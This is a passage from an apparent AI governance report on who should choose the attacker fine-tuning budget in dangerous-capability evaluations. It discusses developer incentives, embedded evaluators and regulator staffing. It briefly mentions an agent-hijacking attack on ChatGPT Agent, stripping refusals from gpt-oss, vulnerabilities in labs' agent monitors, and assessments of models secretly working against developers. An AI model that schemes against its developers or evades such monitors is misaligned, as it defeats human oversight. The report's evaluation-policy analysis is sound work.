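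A company may also test hard because it wants to appear capable, especially in cybersecurity, where customers may pay for a model that finds software flaws. This motive probably matters less in biology, because a company can show customers that its model is good at science without showing that it could help make a weapon.

A developer that accepts a demanding budget can also avoid the consequences by changing the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says in its risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better,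 and Anthropic published both the change and the uncomfortable finding. But in the invented example, raising the threshold from 60% to 65% would clear the model that scored 63% after $1 million of fine-tuning.

### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can start with what the company publishes, but it often leaves out information they need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations so that third parties can assess them. It gives the example of reports that describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. A score is just as hard to interpret when the report omits the attacker budget used to obtain it.

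*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company policies, so even a perfect score would show only that a company had made the right promises. NVIDIA scored 43% for transparency about evaluation results. It promises to record the data from its risk evaluations in the documents that accompany its models, and to warn other developers of severe hazards, but it doesn't specifically promise to share evaluation results or notify governments.

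METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to grading the evidence itself. In March, METR (2026) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

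In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took expected corrections into account and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

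These reviews show that outsiders with access to confidential material can find mistakes as small as a single miscounted answer. They also give developers some support, since METR reached the same overall conclusion as Anthropic both times. But METR relied on what happened after release, and for an open-weight model that evidence comes too late. Neither review covered misuse, so neither tested an assumption about how much an attacker would spend on fine-tuning.

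#### Has more effort changed a conclusion?

The best evidence for the conflict-of-interest argument would be a case where a developer judged a model safe, spent more on testing it, and changed its mind. The published cases come close, but none quite fits. OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it changed its fine-tuning of gpt-oss after outside review, but outsiders can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell whether the changes affected its verdict. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision followed improvements in the model, not a larger test budget.

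The clearest example of a limited effort producing the wrong answer comes from a government evaluator. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped earlier, it would have judged the flaws harmless. This was a test of a product's security, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning affects a dangerous-capability score.

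Outsiders also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems the companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities. So extra effort does find vulnerabilities that companies have missed. It is much harder to establish whether companies hold back because they don't want to find them.

#### Reviewing a test without repeating it

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss rather than repeat it, because repeating it required infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major labs. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published also require assessors to get written approval before publishing. They treat anything assessors create or discover by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, which covers most of what assessors learn before release. OpenAI says it reviews publications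 to protect confidential information and check facts, and it approved METR's critical account of gpt-oss.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough money can repeat the fine-tuning and embarrass the developer if its own tests were too light. This may somewhat deter developers from testing too lightly.

### The alternatives have interests too

#### Evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models. Some decline, and the company says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept access and free model use from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR can afford to refuse payment because donors and other funders committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

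SecureBio, which helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it took money. It follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and keeps control of its methods and analysis. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report but can't use redactions to hide unfavourable findings.

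An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs its cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. A company that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time, which gives evaluators a reason not to argue too hard about the company's choice of attacker. But an evaluator's reputation, and perhaps its funding, also depends on finding problems, so an organisation that raises money to study catastrophic risks could lean towards assuming an attacker who is too strong.

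Few organisations can do this work. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that the EU AI Office chose to develop biological threat evaluations, and had earlier won a similar contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). It also assesses models for developers. Helping a regulator set a demanding attacker budget could strain its relations with companies whose cooperation it needs for its other work.

#### Governments and standards committees

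The AI Security Institute argues that third-party evaluators often have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. It also wants to be a "constructive partner" to developers. It and CAISI both have access to OpenAI's models through voluntary agreements. If either institute insisted on an attacker that OpenAI thought unrealistic, it could lose early access to the next model.

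Governments have their own aims. NIST says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of institutes. Those interests include the success of American AI companies, which would favour a low attacker budget, and protection from attacks that use their models, which would favour a high one. An election could change how the government weighs the two.

Government decisions can be secret too. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. If officials choose an attacker under that framework, the public can't compare that attacker with the ones companies choose.

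Standards committees work more openly, but companies help to write the standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked NIST in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) to add guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to its planned draft on testing, and said that the Forum's own technical reports documented many of the relevant practices. One of the Forum's reports lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outside assessors, based on what the developers expect to be most informative. NIST says it will have no more influence over the final international standard than a typical contributor, so it would have little power to protect a demanding rule if industry delegates wanted a weaker one.

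An evaluator, institute or committee could also be biased, but only the developer loses a product launch when a particular model crosses a threshold. The developer also usually knows how close the model is to crossing it.

### Announcing the budget in advance

Zhang's proposal to set the attacker's resources before testing would stop a developer from reducing them after seeing a bad score, but not from setting them low because it predicted one. In the invented example, the model crosses the 60% threshold after about $180,000 of fine-tuning. A developer that expected this from tests of its previous model could announce a budget of $150,000, keep to it, and report a score of 59.7%.

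Announcing the budget before training begins would make this harder, because the developer would know less about the model. NIST already recommends writing threat profiles at that stage. Developers could also keep the same budget for successive models, as METR would ideally have them do with thresholds, but they would have to update it as fine-tuning became cheaper. In either case, they should justify the budget with evidence about attackers, so that reviewers can question the reasons as well as the amount.

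The plan would have to cover more than money, because testers with $1 million could do one long training run or fifty short ones, and could stop early if the first results looked poor. They would need to state what data they would use and when they would stop. There would be little reason to object if they later tested harder and published both results, but they should have to justify any reduction.

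Someone outside the company would also need to see the plan before the tests begin. Otherwise, the plan would be as hard to check as the thresholds OpenAI pre-registered internally.

### Giving the choice to someone else

A developer could have one team choose which attacker to assume and another decide on release, much as GAO wanted the NRC to keep threat analysis apart from contact with industry. This would help against pressure from a product team with a deadline, but both teams would still work for the same chief executive, and employees who own shares would still gain from the release.

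Staff also have to feel free to disagree. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would weaken an internal team whose job was to argue for a stronger attacker.

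A company's oversight board could appoint a reviewer, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can, but The Next Web reports that the Trust hasn't asked for an outside audit. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on a single client. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to start the fund. That would solve much of the payment problem, but if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would still be collectively choosing who assesses them.

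According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a regulator sends the bank examiners, so the bank can't choose friendlier ones. The EU comes closest to this arrangement for AI, since the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

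### Embedded evaluators so far

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Choosing Accenture is hard to reconcile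 with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details from Reuters. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements involving four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi compares these agreements with Altman's pledge.

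| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
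| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
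| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

Even METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the model's architecture. The team can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. To limit leaks, METR keeps the team's work separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

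OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company so much say over what outsiders examine. Apollo will still have four months, a clear improvement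 on the six days on site that outside researchers had for their report on the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a testing team had stopped fine-tuning early because the scores were getting too high, Apollo could not publish that on the engineer's word. But it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions.

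OpenAI's four assessments also have little to do with attackers. They concentrate on whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch misbehaviour. None of the assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI assumed an attacker with a large enough budget when it tested a model's ability to help with weapons. At Anthropic, SecureBio's work on chemical and biological weapons is the most relevant, but SecureBio has the lowest of the company's three levels of access. METR's team there may be better placed to check, because it has roughly the same access as the risk assessment staff and should be able to see how much they spent on fine-tuning and whether anyone had proposed spending more.

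## Who knows enough to choose well?

METR's team inside Anthropic should be able to see how much the company spent on fine-tuning. To judge whether that was enough, the team would also have to know what a real attacker could spend and what the money would buy. No single organisation knows all of this. A government may know which groups want a biological weapon but not what a month of fine-tuning does to a language model, while a developer usually understands fine-tuning but doesn't know which groups want the weapon.

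### What each party knows

| What someone has to know | Who knows most | What they tend not to know |
|---|---|---|
| What real attackers want and can afford | Intelligence services and the police, plus security companies for hacking | How much fine-tuning would add to those attackers' abilities |
| What a given amount of fine-tuning achieves | Developers | How well the same methods work on rivals' closed models |
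| How this particular model responds | Its developer, and outside evaluators with enough access | Whether a real attacker could use what the model gained |
| What the harmful task demands | Biologists, chemists, hackers and government weapons scientists | How far more training could take the model |

Developers see some attackers directly because people misuse their products. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for RUSI, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate break-ins that may have affected 17 or more organisations. Anthropic could spot this because the attacker worked through its service.

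The same report describes WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on data about malicious software. GPT-J's developers had no way to observe this. A company's misuse records will therefore contain many attackers who only write prompts and few who fine-tune, even though a fine-tuning budget has to reflect the second group.

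Governments also lack information, as the NRC's staff found when they had to extrapolate from attacks on other targets. An agency may have a fair idea of a group's money and membership without knowing whether anyone in it could run a training job.

Developers know the most about fine-tuning, and an institute that wanted to set a $1 million attacker budget would find little published evidence of what an attacker could do with that money. Institutes, however, see a wider range of models. AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. A developer knows its own models in depth, but it can fine-tune a rival's only if the rival publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service.

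Subject experts know what training data an attacker could find and what the attacker would have to create, which determines the data part of the budget. They can also judge whether a higher score matters. For example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and only someone who has worked in a laboratory can judge how much that weakness would hold back an attacker.

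Missing a technique can distort an assessment far more than misjudging the attacker's funds. In the invented example, the score rises four points with every tenfold increase in spending, so an agency that misjudges a group's funds by a factor of ten shifts the result by only four points. Testers who had left the refusals in gpt-oss, however, would have recorded a zero on one set of biology questions. If scores rise that slowly with money, a rough estimate of the attacker's funds is enough, and the assessor should worry more about the testers' skill.

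That advice fails when results change abruptly as the attacker's budget grows. Nobody knows whether it would take $10,000 or $10 million to break the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, and for models like these, a tenfold error in estimating the attacker's budget could change the assessment's conclusion.

### Dividing the work by expertise

The most direct attempt to match evaluation work to expertise is *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It covers who should create the tests, which is a slightly different question from who should set the attacker budget. But it counts working out how harm could happen and building an elicitation method as part of creating a test, so it also covers the choice of attacker.

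They describe four arrangements for building a test. A public institute can build it alone, build it with hired experts, or pay an independent organisation to do it, and a company can build its own. The first two allow the use of classified information but cost more. Independent organisations can experiment more freely, but the institute has less control over quality. Companies have the expertise and can work cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

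To choose between these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who has the expertise in the subject and the method, the security clearances, the money and the model access that the test requires. Among those who do, they then ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough for the stakes. If the best-qualified party has the wrong incentives, they ask whether a public body could tell that the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

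The question about checking is especially relevant to the attacker budget. An official can confirm from computing records that a developer spent $1 million, but only someone who could have run the training can confirm that the developer spent it competently.

In its examples, the memo also assigns public bodies the tests that use deep access and serious elicitation to find out whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the potential harm is large and the work may need classified information. For studies of whether a model helps people who rely only on unclassified information, it recommends paying several independent organisations, and perhaps also requiring companies to build tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access.

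A seven-figure fine-tuning test in biology most resembles the weapons example, so under the memo's logic it would go to a public institute. The institute would first need to acquire the access and the training skill. Secrecy is also a weaker reason for this assignment than it seems. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves caution against overestimating the need for clearances, because many biological tests measure unclassified skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. If secret intelligence is needed only to describe the attacker, an agency could write an unclassified description and someone else could do the fine-tuning.

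The memo applies to AI tests a pattern that *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew from nine evaluation regimes in other industries. Public bodies, or private ones that they appoint, tend to do more of the testing and judging where the risk is high and the information sensitive. Too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient. Some readers may discount the memo's support for publicly funded evaluators because staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which do this kind of work, helped write it. But its case for using public institutes for the most dangerous tests goes against those organisations' interests, which makes that case more persuasive.

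### What it takes to fine-tune a closed model

To fine-tune a closed model, a tester sends training examples to the developer, whose servers adjust a copy of the model. The tester then queries that copy without holding the weights. If the test is for dangerous abilities, the developer also has to accept training data that an ordinary fine-tuning service might reject.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access outsiders might get into three levels and matches each to a standard in the EU Code. The last column of the table is an inference from what each level allows.

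| Level | What the tester can do | What the tester learns about the company's own tests | Standard in the Code | Attacker the tester can imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including a version that doesn't refuse, with safety filters on or off | Brief statements about results and elicitation | Best practice | One who has removed the refusals and added nothing |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on any data, and see how likely the model thought each word was | A detailed account of the methods | State of the art | One who adds skills by training on examples |
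| AL3 | Also choose the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and inspect or change the model's internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More innovative than the state of the art | One who holds the weights |

The company controls which of these attackers an outside evaluator can imitate. At AL1, no evaluator can imitate an attacker who trains a model to be better at biology, whatever budget the risk scenario assumes. Yet Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, suitable for a small update or a model that poses little risk. Thurnherr and colleagues are stricter about open-weight releases, arguing that if users will be able to fine-tune a model, the people designing its tests need equivalent access. They would sometimes require the same for closed models, in case the weights leak.

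Companies have already let outsiders fine-tune closed models on custom data. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing safeguards could handle most of the remaining risk. When they wrote, in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model. They relied on public information, so companies may have granted more access in private. Even AL2 might not be enough to repeat OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which used reinforcement learning rather than only training on examples. A company would have to offer reinforcement learning as well.

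#### Time and information

External evaluators, including the AI Security Institute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against the 20 business days that the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design a new method, build tools for it or repeat a failed test. Fine-tuning for a new skill involves all of that, because the team has to collect data, train, find out what went wrong and train again. A week is probably too short for one good attempt.

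A longer period has a drawback, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. A team that spends a month fine-tuning an early version may end up with results for a version the developer never releases.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company short of time could partly compensate by giving evaluators more information. Information may be more useful than access for judging an attacker budget. An evaluator who knows whether the company tested a fine-tuned version, on what data and for how long can compare that effort with a realistic attacker's without running anything. At AL1, though, the evaluator gets the company's assertions and little to check them against.

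### The security case against access

Developers worry that outsiders will leak or misuse what they are given. Hurel and colleagues rate several kinds of access against risks such as theft and sabotage. They rank the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, as the most dangerous, with their highest rating on four risks: tampering with the model, getting around its safety controls, using it in real attacks, and keeping access after the evaluation ends.

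In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The rating seems too pessimistic for a well-run fine-tuning test. Much of the danger comes from someone altering a model that other people use, which a tester working on an isolated copy can't do. The copy is still a risk because, if the test succeeds, it has the ability the assessment was meant to detect, and a thief could reuse the data that produced that ability. The report's own remedies deal with most of this. They include isolated fine-tuning, logged sessions, vetted staff, credentials that expire automatically and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data.

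Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Their report excludes government regulators, so it doesn't assess what would happen if the European Commission used its new power to demand a model's weights. Government testers may protect secrets better than a small non-profit, but they are also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

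### Staff, pay and computers

A public body can have the right kind of knowledge in principle but too few people to use it. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies that matter most here, and its staffing is the easiest to track.

When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter published a statement calling for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Before enforcement began in August 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had just over 40 people and the whole Office more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Days before enforcement began, Stan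 (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in what is probably the same unit.

The safety unit therefore has about two-fifths of the staff that the chairs asked for. The chairs expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules, so the unit has roughly three to eight officials per company to cover every risk, not just misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would still have fewer than 80. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave about 125 staff for the whole Office, fewer than Virkkunen did, so it is unclear whether the new people have arrived. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160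 people by 2030.

Hiring has been slow at the top as well. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, the safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser. The Code's chairs urged the Commission to copy AISI, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, travelling to California to meet them, paying technical staff far more than usual for government and hiring quickly.

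AISI has also been well funded. The British government gave its forerunner £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 AISI was advertising senior technical posts at up to £145,000 a year. It can also use public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At about $4.50 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier for the H100, a $1 million fine-tuning run would occupy the whole machine for less than two days. AISI would have to share the machine with other researchers, but a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop it from imitating a well-funded attacker. To do that, it needs access to the closed models and people who have trained models at that scale.

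CAISI started with far less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, so one such run would have used a tenth of that year's budget. Its main advantage is its government connections, which include access to sensitive information about attackers. In 2025 the government also asked it to assess AI systems from adversary countries. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can fine-tune them without anyone's permission.

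Staff and legal powers don't guarantee access, either. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers might run the tests that need deep access on behalf of institutes elsewhere. The EU would then not have to build everything itself, but a European regulator would have to rely on British or American testers and their assumptions about the attacker.

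### Wrong numbers and missing intelligence

Companies can fairly object that a public body might set a budget that is wrong or soon out of date. The Code's chairs found that urgent deadlines took up AI Office staff's time, so it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier, and they asked for a separate unit to do so. An office in that position could easily miss a new method that made fine-tuning ten times cheaper. Even well-staffed institutes make errors, as AISI's incident during cyber testing in 2026 showed.

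A mistaken official figure could also do more harm than a mistaken private one. If the figure is too high, it could lead every developer to hold back useful models. If it is too low, a developer can cite it in its defense after something goes wrong, even if its own staff knew that a real attacker could do more.

The usual objection to letting developers set the budget is that they lack threat intelligence and see only their own models. This has some force, since a company can watch the criminals who log in to its service but not those who download a model and retrain it. Developers' figures don't always last either, as Anthropic dropped its 1% rule after about a year. But that change also supports leaving the choice to developers, because Anthropic could make it on its own, whereas a regulator would normally have to consult first.

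Who knows enough depends on the part of the budget. A criminal group's size, money and preparation time change slowly, and governments are better placed than companies to estimate them. The best way to spend $1 million on fine-tuning changes quickly, and developers know most about it. A public body would probably get the training method wrong if it tried to prescribe one, and a developer that relied on its own picture of attackers would be using its weakest evidence.

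Researchers could measure how much of an advantage developers have in fine-tuning. The weights of gpt-oss are public, so AISI could assume the same attacker that OpenAI did, fine-tune the model with its own staff and compare its scores with the ones OpenAI published. If AISI's scores came close, developers' claim that only they can run such a test would look much weaker. If they fell far short, a public body that chose a budget would still need the company's engineers to find out what an attacker could do with it.

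## Would one fixed budget make firms' results comparable?

In its assessment of gpt-oss, OpenAI understated the worst that rival open-weight models could do, because it fine-tuned only its own. Wallace and colleagues explain that they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. To partly fill this gap, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what web browsing could add to an open model. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished its analysis.

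The mismatch barely weakened OpenAI's own argument. Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher was probably more capable.

The same scores would mislead anyone who wanted to rank the models by danger. The next company to publish weights could also compare scores from its own unmodified model with OpenAI's fine-tuned scores and report that its model was no more dangerous than one already in circulation. A common attacker budget would prevent this, provided that everyone agreed on what counts as the same budget for two different models.

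### Same money, same share or same procedure

In an invented example, two developers both assume an attacker with $1 million. Developer A spent $20 million on its training run and rents chips at $2 an hour. Developer B spent $500 million and pays $4 an hour. The $1 million is 5% of A's training cost and 0.2% of B's, and it buys A's testers twice as many chip-hours as B's.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
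|---|---|---|
| Same money ($1 million) | 500,000 GPU-hours | 250,000 GPU-hours |
| Same share (1% of training cost) | $200,000, or 100,000 GPU-hours | $5 million, or 1.25 million GPU-hours |
| Same procedure until gains flatten | Unknown until the tester stops | Unknown until the tester stops |

Equal money is the natural rule if the question is what a particular attacker could do, because a criminal group has the same savings whichever model it downloads. Developers pay different prices for chips, but the attacker would pay the market rate, so testers could convert the attacker's dollars into GPU-hours at one published price and use that many hours, whatever their own chips cost. They should not adjust for model size. If B's model is larger, each step of training uses more computing, so the same GPU-hours will change it less, and a real attacker would face the same obstacle.

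An equal share of training cost has the same drawback as Anthropic's old 1% rule, because the attacker's budget depends on the model. In the example, B's attacker has 25 times as much money as A's. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training. One percent of that is about 9,700 hours on an H100 at peak speed, or roughly $44,000 at the $4.50 rate used earlier. One percent for an equally capable model trained with 10^26 operations would be about $1.25 million, so the model that was cheaper to train would face an attacker with much less money. Outsiders also often don't know what a training run cost, so they couldn't check the developer's calculation.

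Under the third rule, testers would apply the same steps to each model and stop when further spending added little. In a review of ways to compare AI agents, METR describes a similar measure, the score at a "practical plateau", and notes that it has no clear value if the score never levels off. Suppose testers stop once doubling the budget adds less than two points. The model in the report's first invented example gains four points for each tenfold increase, or about 1.2 points per doubling, so they would stop almost at once. A model that gained ten points per tenfold increase would gain about three per doubling, so they would never stop. Somebody has to choose the two-point cut-off, and that choice determines the spending just as a dollar figure would. The rule also fails if fine-tuning results jump, because a model whose score stays flat for 10,000 steps might improve sharply at 50,000,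 after the testers had stopped.

Developers could fix the score at their capability threshold and report the spending needed to reach it, a measure that METR lists. In the first invented example, reaching the 60% threshold would cost about $180,000. Readers could compare that sum with the budget of any attacker they had in mind, without accepting the developer's choice of attacker. If the model never reached the threshold, the tester could report only that the cost exceeded the largest budget tried, so somebody would still have to decide how much to spend before stopping.

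### One protocol across several firms

Public testers already run the same tests on models from different companies. Their experience suggests that identical settings and identical effort are different things.

The international network now called NAAIMES found in its early joint exercises that small changes in method could greatly affect results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, from July 2025, in which every member except the United States took part. For the cybersecurity half, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two unnamed open models on two public hacking benchmarks. The teams all started with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), then varied these settings.

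Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other, so a single fixed temperature could have put one of them at a disadvantage. Under the same cap, one model stopped early and used few tokens, while the other continued for longer and hit the cap more often but achieved little more. UK AISI recommends quick trials on a handful of tasks to find the best settings for each model before the full test. Removing a single tool or altering a single prompt made little difference. The exercise covered only two models and had limited statistical power, so the results are tentative.

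Doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The participants concluded that testers should set the cap just past the point where returns diminish, but warned that the result might not hold for stronger models. It did not hold, and by 2026 AISI was finding gains all the way to 50 million tokens. If the network had fixed 2.5 million as a common budget based on its 2025 data, that budget would have been out of date within a year.

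The other half of the exercise used two language models to judge whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. Two firms could therefore spend the same amount on fine-tuning and still report different scores because they used different judges. NAAIMES has since advised evaluators to score every model in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. For an attacker budget, this would mean fixing the resources and the scoring while letting testers tailor their methods to each model, as an attacker would.

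#### Open and closed models in 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses one protocol to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The protocol consists of five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from 2025.

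UK AISI repeated the short-task comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. In this case, the smaller budget was enough to rank the models, even though it was too small to show what they could do. This is the best available evidence for a fixed common budget. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't look for the methods that suited them best. It also doesn't describe any fine-tuning, which is the advantage open weights give an attacker.

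Equal tokens also conceal a large difference in price. AISI worked out what one 100-million-token run would cost at the developers' advertised rates.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Tokens that $85 would buy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 100 million |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about 185 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about 7 billion |

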